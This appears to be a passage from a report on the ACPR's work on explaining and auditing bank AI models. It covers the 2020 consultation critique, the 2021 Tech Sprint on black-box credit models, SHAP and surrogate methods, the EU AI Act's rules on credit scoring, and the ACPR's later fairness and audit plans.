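Astrid Bertrand had published a critique while the consultation was still open. In Télécom Paris' *The ACPR's guidelines on explainability* (2020), she called the guidelines the most detailed she and her colleagues had seen on the subject in financial services. She considered it a major clarification that even level 4 did not require a full understanding of a model's inner workings, since many compliance professionals had wondered whether they could use black boxes at all for critical functions. In an undated profile, Télécom Paris describes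 her as a doctoral student both there and at the ACPR, and according to the ACPR's *Conférence sur l'IA explicable* (2020), she sat on the same panel as Dupont that November.

Her main criticism was that the paper underestimated what customers need. She cited a Dutch court case as establishing that individuals have a right to understand a model that affects them, even when a human validates its recommendations. She added that judges would not feel bound by a four-level scale. She also wrote that the paper gave consumers only the lowest level, which somewhat overstated its position, since it set level 2 for insurance quotes. But some respondents shared her concern and wanted level 2 as the minimum for any consumer. She noted that the paper had ignored the needs of other regulators. For example, the CNIL, the French data protection authority, may want to check banks' algorithms for discrimination.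 She also doubted that a supervisor could test banks' models in practice, because AI has so many different uses.

The consultation had asked firms what supervisors should require, and later research examined what supervisors themselves need. In *Quel degré de contrôle*, a March 2023 presentation under the names of the Hub and Télécom Paris, Bertrand (2023) outlined a study of explanations for regulators and internal auditors of anti-money-laundering models. That project probably led to the peer-reviewed paper *AI is Entering Regulated Territory*, for which Bertrand, Eagan and colleagues (2024) held workshops with 13 supervisors and 6 banking professionals, using scenarios to study how supervisors audit. They combined the results with a legal analysis to find which anti-money-laundering obligations conflict with opaque AI, and identified seven needs that supervisors have when a bank must justify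 a model. The 19 participants were enough to uncover these needs, but a larger sample would be required to rank them for supervisors in general.

Bertrand and colleagues treat explanations as evidence a bank can use to justify a model, provided the evidence is reliable. The instability that respondents reported in 2020 is therefore a more serious problem for an inspector than the blurred line between levels 2 and 3. A bank can't justify a model to its supervisor with an explanation that changes completely between two almost identical customers.

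## The 2021 test: explaining credit models from the outside

The consultation gathered many opinions about explanatory methods but did not test the methods themselves. The ACPR did that in June and July 2021 at its first Tech Sprint, where teams played the role of an auditor examining a black-box model. According to Dupont's report, the Hub also wanted a practical case for its research on auditing AI systems.

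### Nine models behind an interface

Four lenders volunteered, three of which are named in an ACPR flyer for the event: BPCE, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa and Younited Credit. The four worked with the Hub for about six months on models that predict the credit risk of individual borrowers, and each lender trained its models on its own customers' data. The teams never saw that data or the models' code. They could only send a customer's details through an interface and get back an estimated risk. Each lender also supplied anonymised test data, which had the gaps and errors of real records.

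The event took place twice, once for professionals and once for students, and lasted two days each time. Teams of up to five people spent the first day on the models. On the second day, each team had five minutes to present its explanations to a jury of senior managers from the ACPR and the Banque de France. One team acted out its explanation on stage. The organisers did not reveal what the black boxes contained until after the presentations.

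| Black box | Input variables | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | Boosted trees; a neural network; boosted trees and a random forest combined by a logistic regression |
| B | 63 | A combination of logistic regressions; two random forests trained on different data |
| C | 322 | A random forest |
| D | 8 | Boosted trees; a combination of three boosted-tree models |

Unlike the others, Box D predicted whether a customer would appear in one of the Banque de France's credit-risk registers. The ACPR's 2021 slides show that Box C's model used only 14 of the 322 variables, including the customer's age, average balance and number of consumer loans.

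### SHAP and the cost of a query

SHAP was one of the most popular methods. An analyst using it starts from the model's average prediction and works out how far each fact about an applicant moves the prediction away from that average. But the answer depends on which fact the analyst considers first.

In an invented example, a model's average predicted risk of default is 5%. The prediction for one applicant is 8% given only her income, 12% given only her past payment incidents, and 20% given both.

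- If income comes first, it adds 3 points (from 5 to 8) and the incidents add 12 (from 8 to 20).
- If the incidents come first, they add 7 points (from 5 to 12) and income adds 8 (from 12 to 20).

SHAP averages the two orders. Income contributes (3 + 8) / 2 = 5.5 points and the incidents contribute (7 + 12) / 2 = 9.5. Together they make up the 15 points between the average and this applicant's 20%. With *n* variables, the contribution of variable *i* is

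φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group *S* of the other variables, |S| is the number of variables in the group, and *v(S)* is the prediction when only that group is known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly that group comes before *i*.

The 9.5 points describe the model's prediction and don't show that payment incidents cause default, although a customer who reads them will probably think they do. Dupont quoted a 2020 critique by Elizabeth Kumar, who argued that fixing the mathematical problems with these values requires causal reasoning, which makes the method even more complicated.

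The calculation also takes a lot of computing. Each extra variable doubles the number of groups, so 7 variables give 128 groups and 63 give more than nine billion billion. A model that needs seven values can't run on income alone, so analysts usually fill in the missing values from other customers' records and average the results. With 100 such records, exactly explaining a seven-variable model's result for one applicant takes about 12,700 queries, or three and a half hours at one query a second. SHAP software therefore relies on shortcuts and sampling, but Dupont still listed computing time as an obstacle, especially for complex models, which tend to respond more slowly.

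Slow responses also limited the other favourite method, the global surrogate model. A team sends the black box data on many customers, records its predictions and trains a readable model, such as a small decision tree, to reproduce them. If the tree also agrees with the black box on new customers, it is a fair summary, at least for customers like those in the test. Some teams instead used local surrogates, such as LIME, which imitate the black box only for cases similar to one applicant. These can be unfaithful if the black box's predictions change sharply between similar applicants.

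Dupont was surprised that so many teams chose global surrogates, which need a large number of queries and may gain little if the black box is simple. He thought the teams probably couldn't tell what type of model they had and so couldn't pick a more targeted method. In his appendix on explanations for auditors, he called surrogates difficult to define and even harder to train, especially for an external audit, which the event was meant to simulate.

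### What the teams could and couldn't find out

The Tech Sprint had no common numerical score. The jury judged technical achievement, innovation, presentation and usefulness to bankers and supervisors. Dupont doesn't report how many teams succeeded at each task, although the organisers knew what was in the boxes and could have counted, for example, how many of box C's 14 active variables each team identified. The findings are therefore an organiser's observations about its own event, and some of the teams represented vendors with their own data-science platforms. The reported failures are more convincing than the other findings, since the ACPR had little reason to exaggerate them.

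Dupont concluded that the difficulty of explaining a black box depended more on the complexity of the input data, especially the number of variables, than on the type of algorithm. A random forest was sometimes as hard to explain from the outside as a more complex model. With hundreds of inputs, teams struggled to find the ones that mattered, and the effect of a given variable often changed direction from one explanation to another. The person receiving the explanation also had more correlated factors to make sense of.

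This is plausible and consistent with how SHAP is calculated. But the boxes also came from different banks, with different data and different ways of handling missing values, and only one model had hundreds of inputs. It is better to compare the algorithms within a box, since several used the same variables, but there are no scores to show how much they differed in difficulty.

Working out how a bank had trained its model was extremely hard. Some teams plotted the prediction against one variable at a time to look for signs of decision trees, and others searched the documentation for clues. Dupont knew of no reliable method. The teams also learned little about the training data. For example, they noticed that risk stopped changing for loans of more than ten years and guessed that the bank had few such loans, but they couldn't prove it.

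One task tested this directly, using the two random forests in box B, which differed only in their training data. One was trained on data that gave more weight to customers who had defaulted without any earlier bank incident, so it relied less on past incidents. The organisers had even suggested analysing the two models together to find out what distinguished them, but the task was still too hard in the time available.

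This may be the most worrying result for a supervisor, because an inspector usually has a single model, with no twin to compare it with and no hint that there is something to find. But a real inspection would last longer than a day or two and would not have to cover nine models at once.

The organisers set fairness as a bonus task and the teams rarely examined it, so the event provides almost no evidence on whether an outsider can detect discrimination. In the slides, the sample record for box C includes the customer's sex among the 322 variables but not among the 14 that the model used. That is only partly reassuring, because other variables can stand in for sex.

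Dupont concluded that audit teams should bring a variety of methods and stay flexible throughout the inspection. The vendors' platforms were robust and could process several models in parallel, but they generally treated a model with fewer than ten variables the same way as one with several hundred. Teams that wrote their own tools could adapt them to each model, but the tools were fragile and the teams couldn't give all nine models equal care. The best explanations came from teams that combined data science and engineering with skill in visualisation. A participant quoted in the slides thought that the pure black-box approach had shown its limits and that explaining a model requires both business experts and data scientists.

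### Making explanations easier to read

An explanation that lists 63 contributions is of little use to a customer, even if it is correct. Dupont cited cognitive science research that recommends showing three to five blocks of information at a time, and always fewer than seven. The teams therefore grouped variables. Grouping by subject, such as income with monthly repayments and marital status with employment, is easy to follow but can combine variables that behave differently. Dupont often preferred to group variables that move the prediction similarly.

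Another problem was the gap between explaining one customer and explaining the whole model. The first explanation is faithful but covers a single case. The second covers everyone but is inaccurate for all but the simplest models. The teams tried three compromises:

- **Personas** are invented typical customers. They are easy to picture, but a real customer may not resemble any of them.
- **Ordinary clusters** are groups of customers with similar characteristics, such as homeowners aged 30 to 45.
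- **SHAP clusters** are groups of customers for whom the same variables matter most. Such a cluster might contain people under 25 and people over 60, because age weighs heavily in both cases. It reflects the model's behaviour better but is harder to describe.

The teams disagreed about whether to concentrate on factors that a customer can change, which are more useful to someone who wants to apply again. Loan size is sometimes such a factor, but Dupont does not count household income as one. Some teams pointed out that if an applicant's age contributed to a refusal, the bank has to tell her, because lenders may not base credit decisions systematically and solely on age. An explanation limited to factors she can change would omit her age, the one reason she might be able to challenge.

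### Credit scoring under the AI Act

The European Commission published its draft AI law in April 2021, while the Hub was preparing the Tech Sprint. Credit scoring was the only financial use the draft classed as high-risk. The final Act of 2024 still classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, and adds risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, transparency and human oversight.

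These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains.

*The Legal and Regulatory Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (HCJP, 2025), a report by a legal committee for the Paris financial markets, argues that the AI Act's rules could cover brokers and even technology suppliers as well as banks. Models that banks use only to calculate capital are exempt in principle. But *AI Act et règlementation sectorielle* (Uri and Guebs, 2024), a joint presentation by officials of the ACPR and the National Bank of Belgium, says the Act will inevitably affect these models, because banks must also use their internal ratings in lending decisions.

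ACPR's *Encadrement et surveillance de l’IA dans le secteur financier* (2026), the slides from an industry meeting on 1 July, summarised the Commission's draft guidelines on classification. Under these, a bank's high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person takes part in the decision, but a system that only sets the interest rate on a loan is not high-risk.

It is still unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI. The HCJP understood the Commission to have excluded it, but the ACPR called the Commission's wording ambiguous and said that everyone concerned was uncertain. European financial authorities had tried and failed to have the Act changed on this point. The question matters to lenders that use logistic regression to score credit. One of the nine models in the Tech Sprint, for example, combined such regressions and used 63 variables. If Dupont was right that the inputs matter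 more than the algorithm, an exemption based on the algorithm could cover some models that are hard to explain.

### The ACPR's expected role

The Act leaves most enforcement to national authorities. In *Implementing effective surveillance of AI in the financial sector*, the English version of the article mentioned at the start, Beau (2025) wrote that the ACPR expected to become the market surveillance authority for high-risk systems in French finance. In July 2026, a bill to appoint it was still before Parliament. In a speech that September, Beau said the ACPR would supervise these systems from December 2027.

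An inspector in that role will have far more access than the teams had in 2021. As Uri and Guebs explained, the authority can demand the data used to develop a system and, where appropriate and necessary, its source code. It can also carry out surprise inspections and, as a last resort, ban a system. The difference between the two forests in box B would probably have been much easier to find with the training data. The Tech Sprint is closer to a worst case than to a normal inspection of a bank. Its lessons about many inputs and readable explanations still apply, because an inspector with the code and the data faces those problems too.

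The Act may not settle how explainable a credit model has to be. Uri and Guebs thought it might require neither an interpretable model nor post-hoc methods, as long as the bank's staff can interpret the results and use them properly, but that the rules on banks' capital models could require more. Rudin's case against black boxes is therefore still an open question for supervisors.

### The earlier work in the ACPR's current plans

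The ACPR still cites the work of 2020 and 2021, as its own rather than as Dupont's. In its July 2024 review, it presented a new programme on auditing algorithms as an extension of earlier work, including the discussion paper and the Tech Sprint. It also listed research from 2023 on explaining automated investment advice to life insurance customers, one of the projects Dupont had announced at the end of his report. There he also proposed further work on fairness and on audits that take account of the people using a system. In his article, Beau cites the 2018 and 2020 papers and the 2019 workshops, but says the ACPR still has to develop a full policy.

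The ACPR has since built its own tools, such as LUCIA, which tests banks' anti-money-laundering models on large volumes of transactions. No record connects Dupont with LUCIA.

By July 2026, the ACPR had four priorities for auditing AI: performance and robustness, explainability, fairness, and cybersecurity and privacy. Fairness, which the 2020 paper had treated as part of data management, is now a separate priority. *L'équité algorithmique dans le secteur financier*, a discussion paper by Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026), covers this question, which the teams had mostly left alone. Chhun, Fliche and Uri consider it largely obsolete to rely on leaving sensitive variables out of a model. At the July meeting, the ACPR illustrated why with a model that predicted car insurance claims. The model was not given the driver's sex, but almost reconstructed it once it had about ten other variables.

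Chhun and colleagues compare three ways to measure fairness between groups. For credit, a bank could aim for each group to have the same approval rate, the same error rates, or the same repayment rate among approved borrowers. If the groups differ in their actual risk, no model can achieve all three, so the bank has to choose and give its reasons. Like the 2020 paper, this one is not an official position. The ACPR opened it to consultation until 30 September 2026.

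The ACPR plans to publish a discussion paper on explainability in late 2026 or early 2027. In its plans, it drew on its previous work, including the Tech Sprint, to argue that people too often treat explainability as purely technical and neglect the person receiving the explanation. It also warned that explanations can mislead. To prepare the paper, it invited financial firms to volunteer AI systems already in production for one-to-one workshops, much as it had done in 2019.
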